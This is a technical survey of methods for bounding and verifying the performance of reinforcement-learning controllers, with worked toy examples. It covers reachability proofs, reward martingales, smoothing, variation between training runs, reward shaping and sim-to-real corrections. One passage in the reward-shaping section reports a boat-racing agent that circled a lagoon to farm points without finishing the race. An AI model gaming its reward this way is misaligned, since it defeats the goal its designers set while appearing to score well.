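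The proof can cover unlimited time if all the new states lie inside sets that the analysis has already covered, because later steps then cannot reach any states outside those sets. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) applies this idea to learned controllers for a bouncing ball, adaptive cruise control and a pole on a cart.

### Policies that are easier to verify

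On real tasks, the excess added at each step can build up until the reachable set is useless. Dong, Zhao and colleagues ran into this problem in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, with a policy that docks an underwater vehicle. The bounds from an existing tool, POLAR, were too loose after 50 steps. Their improved version treats a ReLU unit exactly whenever its input cannot change sign, as with h₁ in the example. They compared the two versions by starting from a fresh set at every step, so the comparison does not show how many steps ahead the new version can give useful bounds.

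Dong and colleagues also combined proof with sampling. They drew 500 starting points from data collected in a water tank, and each proof covered a small set of states around one of those points. They used the results to estimate reliability over the whole range of starting points. This estimate is more cautious than one from individual simulated runs, but it isn't a worst-case bound, because the starting points are a sample.

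Another approach is to train the policy so that its reachable sets stay small. During training, Wendl and colleagues pass a whole set of perturbed observations through the network and penalize the width of the resulting set of commands. This works because policies differ in how strongly they respond to sensor error. With the toy controllers, an error of ±0.1 changes the command by ±0.12 under u = −1.2x, but only by ±0.05 under u = −0.5x.

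The team trained policies for two simplified drones, a pendulum and a vehicle that drives around an obstacle. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Verification succeeded for perturbations up to nine times as large as for standard training. For the vehicle, the team also timed four verification tools:

| Tool | Standard policy | Set-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2 s |
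| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | could not verify | 4 s |
| NNV | could not verify | 1,903 s |

JuliaReach and NNV failed on a standard policy that the other two tools proved safe. The factor of nine therefore has two causes, which the experiments do not separate. The set-trained policies respond less to perturbations, and the calculated sets are closer to the exact ones.

Adversarial training, which exposes a policy to deliberately harmful observations, produced policies that beat the standard ones under the attack used in training, but their proved bounds were no better. Policies from set-based training can do worse than standard ones when perturbations are small or absent, and the most robust drone policy climbed or descended to its target more slowly. The simpler version of set-based training took less than twice as long as standard training.

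Wendl and colleagues also trained policies for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They could test these policies only with attacks, because the verification tools did not support the complex dynamics of MuJoCo, the physics simulator used in many standard robot tasks.

### Bounds on the average return

A worst-case proof can be too pessimistic when sensor noise is random and its distribution is known. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, prove bounds on the average return instead. Their method needs a function h that assigns a number to every state. Let r be the reward for the current step, s′ the next state, and E the average over the sensor noise. For an upper bound on the return, every state s before the end of the task must satisfy

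r + E[h(s′)] ≤ h(s)

For a lower bound, another function must satisfy

r + E[h(s′)] ≥ h(s)

If h lies between K and K′ at the end of the task, the average return from a starting state s₀ is at most h(s₀) − K in the first case and at least h(s₀) − K′ in the second.

To see why the upper bound holds, suppose all rewards are positive. The first condition means that in each step h falls, on average, by at least the reward earned. On average, the total reward therefore can't exceed the total fall in h, which is at most h(s₀) − K.

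For example, a robot is d steps from its dock, and in each step noise gives it a 20% chance of staying where it is. The reward is 1 per step, so the return counts the steps to the dock. The function h = 1.3d satisfies the first condition, because

1 + 1.3(d − 0.8) = 1.3d − 0.04

and h = 1.2d satisfies the second in the same way. From ten steps away, the robot therefore needs between 12 and 13 steps on average. The exact answer is 12.5, and the proof did not require anyone to know it.

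For a real controller, Zhi and colleagues train a neural network to serve as h. They check the condition at the points of a grid, add any points that fail to the training data, and repeat. To cover the states between grid points, they require the condition to hold by a margin that depends on the grid spacing and on how fast the plant, the policy and h can change. This margin loosens the bounds. The check for the upper bound also replaces the reward in each state with the highest reward anywhere, which loosens that bound further unless every step earns the same reward.

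The grid also limits how many states the system can have. With 50 points per dimension, two states need 2,500 grid points, four need 6.25 million, and six need about 16 billion.

Zhi and colleagues tried the method on MountainCar, a pole on a cart, and two small systems called B1 and B2. For the pole and B1, the average of 200 simulated runs from each starting state lay between the two bounds, often close to both. They report the same conclusions for MountainCar and B2. Finding one bound took 1,310 to 2,302 (apparently seconds) for the pole, which has four states, and 546 to 1,225 for B1, which has two. The proofs assume that the noise distribution is correct, that the plant has no other randomness, and that runs end after a finite time on average.

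The paper also bounds the probability of a return far from the average, but the proof appears to contain an error. It relies on a large change over a whole run being no more likely than an equally large change in a single step. However, a random walk that moves one unit at a time can't move five units in one step, but it can in ten. A correct bound would be weaker for longer runs. The bounds on the average do not depend on this part of the proof.

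### Bounds on the probability of failure

Actuator faults often have known probabilities too. Bacci divides the state space into regions and models how the controller moves the system between them. Bacci then uses this model to calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure for each starting region.

In the toy plant with u = −1.2x, suppose each command has an independent 10% chance of getting lost and the controller fails if the error exceeds 1.5. A lost command lets the error grow by 20%, while a successful one removes it permanently. From a starting error of 1.1, two lost commands in a row raise the error to 1.58, so the probability of failure is 1%. From 0.9, failure takes three lost commands in a row, so the probability is 0.1%.

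If one region covers all starting errors from 0.9 to 1.1, the method has to give the whole region the higher upper limit on the failure probability, 1%. Splitting the region at 1.04 lowers the limit for the smaller starting errors to 0.1%. Bacci refines the regions this way. For the pole on a cart, the upper limit was close to zero over large parts of the starting range.

The network itself adds uncertainty, because it may choose different actions within one region. The method splits such a region until each part has a single action. Some policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that can vary within a region. A car might brake with a probability of 0.6 in one corner and 0.7 in another. Bacci then gives the model a range of probabilities and assumes the most harmful value in that range. Narrower ranges give a tighter bound but require many more regions.

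### Bounds without a model of the plant

Smoothing requires only a simulator. The engineer adds random noise to every observation before the policy receives it. An attacker who shifts the observations slightly then has only a limited effect, because the distributions of noisy observations with and without the shift overlap heavily.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 200, and the policy averages 190 with the added noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the attacker's total shift is at most 0.1, the probability of any event can change by at most 20 percentage points. The average return can therefore fall by at most 20% of the range, or 40, so it stays at about 150 or more.

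*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) derives bounds from the returns of individual runs as well as the average return. For perturbed observations, these bounds were tighter than those of an earlier smoothing method, especially on the Atari game Freeway, which has far more inputs than the systems in the other studies. The paper also extends the method to attackers who change a limited number of actions.

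Because the bounds come from 10,000 sampled runs, they hold with 99% confidence rather than certainty. They apply only to the policy with the added noise. More noise makes the policy harder to attack, but too much lowers its return even without an attacker.

The limit on the attacker is stricter than it looks because it covers the whole run. In the example, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts over all steps must stay below 0.1. A constant sensor bias of 0.01 would reach 0.14 after 200 steps and fall outside the guarantee. Reachability analysis avoids this problem because its limit applies to each step separately.

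### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Largest system in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Stability margins | A linear model of the loop | A flexible aircraft with four states |
| Reachability | Plant equations, network weights and limits on each error | A drone with six states |
| Reward martingales | Plant equations, network weights and the noise distribution | A pole on a cart, with four states |
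| Failure probability by region | Plant equations, network weights and fault probabilities | A pole on a cart, with four states |
| Smoothing | A simulator and many runs | An Atari game |

Raz and colleagues' emergency-descent policy may be small enough for reachability analysis, since it has only four inputs and makes about 35 decisions per flight. A proof could cover the constant 2° error in the angle of attack that their tests left out. However, the policy chooses among 11 fixed angles, and whenever some possible states lead to one angle and others to another, the proof has to follow both choices. If that happened at every decision, there would be 2³⁵ branches, or about 34 billion. Merging similar branches would keep the number manageable, but each merger makes the reachable set larger and the bound looser.

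## How do tuning, random seeds and reward shaping affect the bounds?

Each bound so far, whether from samples or from proofs, applies to one policy with fixed weights. If Raz and colleagues retrained their descent policy, even with the same code and reward, they would get different weights, and the new policy would need its own tests.

### One policy and the recipe behind it

A training recipe consists of the learning algorithm, its settings, the reward function and the simulator. Each training run also has a random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights, the actions it tries and the noise during training. A tester can ask how one finished policy performs as w varies, or how much the policies from one recipe differ. Test reports often merge these two questions.

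*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a training recipe and its settings to a subspecies of rat, and each trained policy to one animal. If we test one policy thousands of times, like running one rat through a maze thousands of times, we learn a lot about that policy but very little about the next one trained the same way.

Suppose a tester trains m policies and runs each of them n times. If results vary between policies with a standard deviation of σₚ, and between rollouts of the same policy with a standard deviation of σᵣ, the overall average has a typical error of

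√(σₚ²/m + σᵣ²/(mn))

With σₚ = 10 and σᵣ = 20, the estimate for the recipe has an error of 10 after 10,000 rollouts of one policy, but 2.2 after one rollout of each of 100 policies.

The Clopper-Pearson bound leads to the same conclusion for pass/fail results. If a single training run passes, it shows with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of training runs would pass. If ten out of ten pass, the lower bound rises to 74%.

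An operator who buys one policy and never retrains it can ignore the other policies that the training recipe might have produced, but a developer who will retrain after every change to the aircraft must consider them, as must a researcher who claims that an algorithm is robust.

Training runs can fail even on easy tasks. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) trained DQN, an algorithm whose network estimates the future reward of each possible action, 250 times to balance a pole on a cart. About 70% of the runs had average returns near 20, and the other 30% were near 250. The mean was about 90, which is not close to either group. These returns include the early attempts in each run, so the finished policies may have been better.

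On a small navigation task called PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly. A study with ten training runs has a 60% chance of including none of these failures. In other simulations by Patterson and colleagues, some moon-lander policies flew off into space, and some cliff-walking policies always jumped straight over the edge. One popular summary averages only the middle half of the runs, ranked by performance, which would leave out these failures. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that studies still often overlook variation between runs on a single task.

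### A range for the next training run

A tolerance interval over training runs is a range that contains, at a chosen confidence level, at least a chosen share of the policies a recipe would produce. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN 50 times on Mountain Car, with new seeds for the agent and the simulator each time. They calculated tolerance intervals for 90% and 70% of runs at 95% confidence.

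The simplest method sorts the 50 results and makes no assumption about their distribution. To cover at least 90% of future runs with 95% confidence, the interval must span all 50 results, because leaving out the worst and the best would lower the confidence to 75%. To cover 70%, it can span the fifth-worst to the fifth-best. An engineer who cares only about poor results can use a one-sided limit. With 95% confidence, at least 90% of future runs will do better than the second-worst of the 50.

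As the number of training runs grows, a confidence interval for mean performance shrinks toward zero width, while a tolerance interval converges to the true spread of performance across runs. A wide tolerance interval may therefore mean that the training procedure is unreliable rather than that there were too few runs.

Patterson and colleagues calculated the DQN intervals separately at each time step, so a run that is inside the interval at one step may be outside it at another. The intervals also don't show how returns are distributed within them. In 1,000 other runs of DQN on Mountain Car, most final returns were near −450 and some were near −250, so a typical result may be at one end of the interval rather than in the middle.

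A bound that covers both the training recipe and the uncertain conditions requires many training runs and many rollouts of each resulting policy. Suppose a tester wants to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of training runs produce a policy with a success rate of at least 95%. One way is to train 36 policies and run each 142 times without a failure, for a total of 5,112 rollouts. The same number of successful rollouts of one policy would show that its success rate is above 99.9%, but would show only that at least 5% of training runs produce a policy that meets the 95% target.

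### Trading average return for consistency

Even a single policy can be inconsistent from one rollout to the next. Flageat and colleagues propose to score policies with a lower confidence bound:

LCB = P − ασ

Here P is the mean return over many rollouts of one policy, σ is the spread of those returns, and the user chooses α. With α = 0, the score is the mean. A larger α favors consistent policies.

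For σ, they recommend the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the returns from their own median. A few unusual rollouts hardly affect it, which is a serious drawback for safety. Suppose their breakfast robot earns 100 for a superb breakfast, which it makes on 85% of mornings, and 0 for burned eggs, which it makes on the rest. More than half of the returns equal the median of 100, so the median absolute deviation is zero. The robot therefore scores 85 for every α, the same as a robot whose breakfasts always earn 85. With the standard deviation, which is 36, and α = 0.5, the first robot's score drops to 67.

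Despite its name, the score isn't a lower bound on performance, because it has no confidence level. Together with the standard deviation, it can be used to derive such a bound. For any distribution, at most 1/(1 + α²) of rollouts fall α or more standard deviations below the mean, which is 10% for α = 3. This requires the true mean and standard deviation, and estimates of both from a small sample can be inaccurate.

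A small spread can also mean that a policy is consistently bad. On a simulated four-legged robot with noisy commands, policies from SAC, a widely used algorithm, had a median absolute deviation of 119, compared with less than 1 for policies from an evolutionary method. We can't tell from these figures which policies walk better.

The same formula works for comparing recipes if P and σ come from many training runs.

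### How much do the learning settings matter?

The best setting can depend on which bound the developer cares about. One example is the step size, or learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's weights. In the 2024 study by Patterson and colleagues, which trained DQN to balance a pole, a step size of about 0.001 produced the best runs, 0.002 the best average, and 0.008 the best worst case. Most developers tune for the average, which here would mean choosing a step size with poorer worst-case performance than 0.008.

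Tuning is also noisy. Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms 250 times with each setting on six small tasks, then drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 studies. With three training runs per setting, the ranking of the algorithms was wrong in 7% to 54% of the simulated studies, depending on the task. With 30 runs, the error rate still reached 22% on one task.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) finds that most algorithms are sensitive mainly to one to three settings. In 54 Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. In 57 continuous-control environments, which are closer to the controllers discussed here, the top three settings accounted for 54% to 78% of the total association between settings and results. These settings often changed from one environment to the next, so it is hard to know in advance which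 ones will matter most.

*RE-SAC* (2026), which presents a learning method for managing bus fleets, also tests it on simulated robots. The method uses an ensemble, a group of networks that estimate future reward together. The returns below are means and standard deviations over five seeds and the last quarter of the evaluations:

| Networks in the ensemble | Ant (four legs) | HalfCheetah (two legs) |
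|---|---|---|
| 2 | training diverged | training diverged |
| 5 | 2,621 ± 5,262 | 16,356 ± 3,995 |
| 10 | 6,829 ± 8,586 | 16,171 ± 4,436 |
| 20 | 7,012 ± 8,920 | 16,487 ± 2,803 |

The collapse with two networks is clear, but the apparent gain on Ant from 5 to 20 networks could easily be due to chance, since the standard deviations are larger than the means.

*Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) compared four tasks and found that HalfCheetah was the most sensitive to hyperparameter settings, while performance on a pendulum-balancing task was stable across most ranges. A training method that tolerates imperfect tuning on a simple task like the pendulum may therefore still be sensitive to it on a harder one.

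The length of training may also affect which settings perform best. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, trained 20 agents with each of four groups of settings to defend a simulated computer network. Changing one setting drastically altered performance measured after 2.5 million steps. Agents trained with two of the groups were still improving at that point, so a longer test could have given a different ranking.

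Developers often choose settings using a simulator fitted to limited data, so the choice depends on errors in the fit. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead refit the simulator many times to resampled data and pick the setting with the best average performance across all the versions (*Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*). They prove that this has an advantage in a simple problem where a learner repeatedly chooses between two options with noisy rewards. In that problem, too little exploration reduces long-run performance far more than too much, and averaging over simulators favors more exploration. The method also chose reward-shaping settings more reliably for simulated robots. However, the proof covers learners that keep learning in use, so it doesn't apply to a policy with fixed weights, which no longer explores.

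### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide the learner, for example for getting closer to a target. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that does not change which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), and every step from s to s′ earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

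where γ is the discount factor. For the toy plant, Φ could be −|x|, so that the potential rises as the error shrinks. Over a whole run, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. Only −Φ(s₀) remains if the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. This term depends on the starting state but not on the policy, so shaping shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

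If the run stops after T steps, an extra term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and a policy can raise its score by ending in a state with a high potential. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the original result covers tasks that run forever or end in a state the system cannot leave. In fixed-length tasks, setting the final potential to zero removes the extra term.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any change to the reward other than rescaling or potential-based shaping may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent learned to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored 20% more than human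 players on average without finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) attributes this to shaping rewards that did not come from a potential. With a potential and no discounting, the shaping rewards would have added up to zero over each full circle.

### Why the trained policy can still change

The theorem concerns the best possible policy, but training stops after a finite time and usually finds a different one. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward for each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2011) proves that, during training, a learner with potential-based shaping behaves exactly like one without it whose Q-values start out higher by Φ(s). This holds for almost all the usual ways of choosing actions.

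Starting values strongly affect how long learning takes. If they are too low, the time a learner needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are optimistic and the task has no randomness, that time grows only polynomially. Two developers with the same training budget but different shaping potentials may therefore get very different policies, even though the best policy is the same for both.

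Adding a constant c to the potential changes each shaping reward by −(1 − γ)c, so with γ = 0.99 and c = 10, the reward at every step falls by 0.1. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such shifts to speed up learning on Cart Pole and Mountain Car without changing which states the potential favors.

Another reason the theorem gives little assurance of robustness is that policies with almost the same return can have very different safety margins, as Venkataraman and Seiler found for the flexible aircraft. If shaping steers training from one of these policies to another, worst-case performance changes greatly with little change in the average return.

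### Rewards that encode a control requirement

Shaping can also make the return a test of whether a run meets its specification. *Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues, 2023) does this for two common requirements: the state must enter a goal region by a given settling time, and it must then stay there for a given period. The size of the region is the allowed steady-state error.

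Their method adds a reward for every step inside the region and a penalty for leaving it. The designer chooses both so that no run that breaks a requirement can earn more than a threshold. For example, suppose the state must enter the region by step 10 and must not leave before step 31. Each step inside earns 1, there are no other rewards, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

1. A run that never enters earns 0.
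2. A run that enters at step 11 and stays forever earns 0.9¹⁰/(1 − 0.9) = 3.487. Any later entry earns less.
3. A run that is inside at every step except step 30 would earn 9.95 without a penalty. A penalty of 138 for leaving, discounted by 0.9²⁹, reduces this to 3.45.

Any run with a return above 3.49 must therefore meet both requirements, but runs with lower returns can meet them too. For example, a run that enters at step 10 and leaves at step 31 meets both, even though the penalty makes its return negative.

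For a recorded run, checking the settling time directly is simpler. The shaped reward helps during training, because it rewards the controller for meeting the requirement itself. De Lellis and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the best policy satisfies the requirement. They tried the method on an inverted pendulum and a simulated moon landing.

The penalty can become impractically large. If the state must stay inside until step 100, the example needs a penalty of about 220,000. A discount factor closer to 1 would make it much smaller. A result above the threshold also covers only one starting state and one set of conditions. To cover more, a tester can count the runs above the threshold as successes and bound the success rate.

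### Bounds in physical units

Developers who change the reward also change the scale of the return. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged in standard Q-learning. However, multiplying them by ten also makes every bound on the return ten times as large.

Changing the weights of different reward terms causes more confusion, as the toy plant shows. Let the cost be the sum of squared errors plus a weight times the sum of squared commands. For gains between 0.8 and 1.2, the worst cases are:

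| Controller | Squared errors | Squared commands | Total, weight 1 | Total, weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −1.2x | 1.06 | 1.53 | 2.59 | 5.65 |
| u = −0.5x | 2.78 | 0.69 | 3.47 | 4.86 |

The first controller has the lower worst-case cost when the weight is 1, but the second does when the weight is 3. If one team reports 2.59 with a weight of 1 and another reports 4.86 with a weight of 3, readers can't tell from those numbers which controller is better. They can still compare the columns for errors and commands, because those mean the same thing whatever reward each team used in training.

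Potential-based shaping preserves the order of policies but can change which starting condition looks worst, because it adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, a term that varies with the starting state. A tester searching for the worst starting altitude should therefore use the original reward or, better, a physical measure such as the time to land.

A time limit on the test can distort the return too. Patterson and colleagues ended runs of one algorithm on Mountain Car after 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. The algorithm looked better and much more consistent with the shorter limits, because they cap the points a car can lose when it never reaches the top.

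Wolgast (2025), in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design for Learning the Optimal Power Flow*, adjusts the reward and other parts of the training environment for power-grid controllers, but scores each policy by two measures that don't depend on the reward. One is the share of invalid solutions compared with a conventional solver, and the other is the average excess cost of the valid ones. A reader needs both, because a policy that solves only the easy cases could have a low excess cost.

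### Does training under variation raise the lower bound?

Domain randomization aims for a good average over many versions of the plant. Adversarial training, such as Tessler and colleagues' training against an opponent, aims for a good result in the worst version. The toy plant shows what each can gain and what it costs. Suppose the actuator can wear out, so that its gain b lies between 0.4 and the nominal 1. The best controllers of the form u = −kx are:

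| Goal of training | k | Cost at b = 1 | Average cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal plant only | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 2.08 |
| Average over all gains | 1.63 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.43 |
| Worst gain | 1.71 | 1.36 | 1.11 | 1.36 |

Training to minimize the average cost over the range of gains removes most of the excess worst-case cost, even though the worst case isn't the training objective. Training for the worst gain removes slightly more, but it raises the cost on the nominal plant further. If the gain instead ranges from 0.8 to 1.2, the nominal controller already has the lowest worst-case cost, so neither method can improve on it.

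Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, report a similar pattern for simulated plants. Their policies choose a command and how long to wait before the next one, with longer waits saving communication. A safety layer predicts the next state and hands control to a conventional backup controller if the prediction is out of bounds. The team trained some policies at the nominal mass and others with masses from 60% to 140% of nominal:

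| Plant | Interventions at 0.7 times nominal mass, nominal training | The same, varied training | Time between updates at nominal mass, nominal and varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 30.48% of steps | 0.00% | 0.397 s and 0.389 s |
| Cart-pole | 13.91% | 0.16% | 0.317 s and 0.319 s |
| Quadrotor | at most 0.2% | almost no change | 0.290 s and 0.290 s |

The quadrotor gained almost nothing because its backup engages 9° before the controller would run out of force, while the pendulum has a margin of only 1.9°.

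The loss of nominal performance looks negligible. The pendulum's updates came 2% more often, which may be a real effect because three training runs with different seeds differed by only about 0.001 seconds. The cart-pole's slight improvement is well within its 0.014-second variation between seeds. But the time between updates doesn't measure how steadily a policy holds the pole, which could swing further even if the update rate stayed the same.

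These results are encouraging, but each intervention rate is an average at one mass, apparently from one training run of each kind, so they don't give lower bounds on performance. The large drops on two plants are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but they don't show how often varied training would produce such a policy. Every run ended safely even without varied training, because the backup intervened, so the improvement was in how often it had to.

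Mass is also only one entry in w. In a separate test, a constant torque equal to a quarter of the motor's maximum triggered the pendulum's backup on 88.54% of steps. Training has to include the right variations, as the delivery drone's training did by including wind.

The evidence for adversarial training is weaker. Unlike set-based training, it did not improve the proved bounds in Wendl and colleagues' experiments, and the robust algorithms that Glossop and colleagues tested had no consistent advantage. Adversarial training exposes only the weaknesses that its particular attacks target, so the trained policy still needs a separate search for failures or a proof of its bounds.

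Part of the nominal cost comes from using one fixed rule for every plant. If the toy controller knew the gain b, it could use u = −1.2x/b and reach the minimum cost of 1 for every gain in the range, as long as the actuator could deliver the larger commands. Haroon and colleagues considered including the mass as an input to their policies, but left it out because an operator may not know it. A controller that receives an estimate of such a quantity during operation, as with FaultNet, can avoid some of the added cost.

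## Do the bounds hold in untested environments and on real hardware?

The bounds on a policy's performance can carry over to another copy of a tested robot. They can also carry over to a machine that differs from the simulator in ways nobody has measured, but this requires much stronger assumptions.

### New environments from the same distribution

An environment here is one set of values for everything that stays fixed while a machine is in use, such as its mass or a sensor's bias. Noise and starting states can vary between runs in the same environment.

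In the breakfast robot example, 15% of robots have a faulty heat sensor and always burn the eggs. If a tester has ten robots cook 100 breakfasts each, there is a 20% chance that none of the ten has the fault and all 1,000 breakfasts succeed. Pooling those runs gives a Clopper-Pearson lower bound of 99.7% on the success rate at 95% confidence, although the true rate over all robots is 85%. As with training runs, the test contains only ten independent results for this fault, and they show only that at least 74% of robots are sound, at the same confidence level.

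In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues treat the two levels separately. Let J be the policy's mean performance in one environment, and let B be a threshold that the engineer fixes in advance, such as a success rate of 80%. The procedure is:

1. Draw n environments at random.
2. Run the policy many times in each one and calculate a lower bound on J, which may be wrong with probability β.
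3. Count the environments whose lower bound is below B, and call this number k.
4. Use n, k and β to calculate an upper limit ε on the share of all environments in which J is below B.

Their theorem states that, with confidence 1 − δ, a new environment meets the threshold with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε solves

P[Bin(n − k, 1 − β) ≥ K] − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = P[Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K]

Bin(n, p) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p. K is how many of the n − k passing environments must have correct lower bounds. The engineer can try every K and keep the smallest ε, because dividing δ by n + 1 allows for this choice. The right-hand side is the Clopper-Pearson calculation for n − K failures in n trials. The left-hand side is the error allowance remaining after subtracting the chance that too few of the lower bounds are correct.

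Schnitzer and colleagues use the example of a robot that must take five steps along a track and slips off with probability p at each step. Its success rate is (1 − p)⁵, which is 90% for p = 2% and 59% for p = 10%. The success rate meets a threshold of 80% only if p is at most 4.4%. They drew 250 values of p and ran the policy 1,000 times for each. Because they had chosen the distribution of p, they could calculate the true share of environments in which the success rate was above any given threshold. The share certified at 99% confidence was slightly below the true share.

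The lower bounds make the certificate conservative. With β = 0.0001, the value used in the paper's main experiments, an environment with 900 successes in 1,000 runs has a lower bound of about 86%, so it meets a threshold of 85% but not one of 88%.

A shorter calculation gives a stronger result than the theorem. If the policy misses the threshold in a share ε of environments, each sampled environment has at least a (1 − β)ε chance of producing a lower bound below B. The engineer can therefore treat k as the number of failures in n trials, calculate the Clopper-Pearson upper limit, and divide it by 1 − β. If all 250 environments pass, this shows with 99% confidence that the policy meets the threshold in at least 98.2% of new environments. The theorem guarantees only 94.1% for the same β.

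Schnitzer and colleagues base their proof on the scenario approach. Each sampled environment sets a constraint, the engineer finds the best solution that satisfies all of them, and the theory limits the chance that this solution violates the constraint set by a new environment. For example, the engineer might claim the highest performance level that the controller reaches in every sampled environment. If J is known exactly in each, 59 environments are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the controller will reach that level in at least 95% of new ones.

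The engineer needs a larger sample if they also use it to tune the design. In convex problems, where any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, choosing two numbers requires 93 environments and choosing three requires 124. These are the same sample sizes as for success rates with one and two failures, respectively.

The two-level method needs no more data for a complicated robot than for a simple one. Schnitzer and colleagues tested it on the simulated robots Cheetah and Walker, with mass and body size scaled by factors from 0.37 to 2.7, and on a robot that had to visit colored zones in a given order. They compared the certificates with shares estimated from 10 million runs for each set of environments. The certificates never exceeded these estimates and were especially close to them where most environments met the threshold. The policies for Cheetah and Walker received the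 mass and size as inputs. A policy without this information would probably do worse, but the method would be just as valid.

A guarantee about mean performance suits a warehouse robot that will work in the same building for years. In an emergency descent, however, the operator cares about a single run in whichever vehicle is descending. In that case, the engineer can pool all the runs, provided each one takes place in a newly drawn environment.

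### When the simulator's distribution is wrong

If Raz and colleagues' 50 successful descents had been independent, they would have shown with 95% confidence that the success rate in the simulator is at least 94.2%. If the real probability of any outcome differs from the simulated one by at most 5 percentage points, the lower bound on the real success rate would be 89.2%, at the same confidence level.

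Vincent and colleagues derive similar corrections for other performance measures. They assume that, for every cost c, the share of runs with a cost of at most c is no more than α lower in reality than in the simulator. Changes that only reduce costs therefore need no correction. For the toy plant with an actuator gain between 0.8 and 1.2, 1,000 runs and a known cost limit of 10, the typical upper bounds are:

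| Measure | Correction | α = 0 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% quantile | Bound the 95% quantile instead | 1.051 | 1.056 |
| Mean | Give 5% more of the weight to the highest possible cost | 1.37 | 1.82 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | Give 50% more of the weight to the highest possible cost | 4.5 | 9.0 |

The quantile hardly moves here because the toy plant's cost rises gently. If a policy crashes in 7% of simulated runs, its 90% quantile might look harmless while its 95% quantile is the cost of a crash. With α = 0.05, no bound on the 95% quantile is possible either, because the real machine might crash in 5% of runs even if the simulated one never does.

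More simulated runs do not reduce this problem. Suppose a policy fails in 4% of simulated runs and 5% of real ones. After 10,000 simulated runs, the upper limit on the failure rate will be about 4.3%, which is below the real rate. With only 50 runs, the upper limit is at least 5.8%, so it would cover the real rate, but only because it is imprecise. Vincent and colleagues advise against relying on that imprecision and recommend adding α explicitly.

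They checked the corrected failure bound on the simulated Ant robot by changing how widely its starting states varied. With allowances (α) of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, the bound reached its intended confidence level whenever the true shift was within the allowance. They acknowledge that α may be hard to specify. Runs in the same simulator can't supply it, so it has to come from the real machine or from knowledge of how that machine will be used.

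### From small model errors to the return

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, converts errors in a simulator's one-step predictions into a limit on the error in the return. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1. For each state, we add up the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next state, and call the largest such sum ε_T. If the expected reward for a step is off by at most ε_R, then

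|real return − simulated return| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Suppose the rewards are exact, γ is 0.99 and ε_T is 0.01. The limit is

0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5

The highest possible return is 100, so according to the lemma, misplacing half a percent of the probability at each step could change the return by about half its range.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this overstates the problem. The usual proof adds a new error at every step, even after the errors have used up more than the entire probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which is 61% after 100 steps in the example. The resulting limit is

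1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With γ = 0.99 and exact rewards, the two limits are:

| ε_T | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.05 | 247.5 | 71.2 |

No formula can give a smaller limit from the same information. If a simulated robot stands forever and earns 1 at every step, while the real robot has a 0.5% chance per step of falling and never getting up, their returns differ by exactly 33.1. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress must come from how developers train the simulator rather than from sharper analysis.

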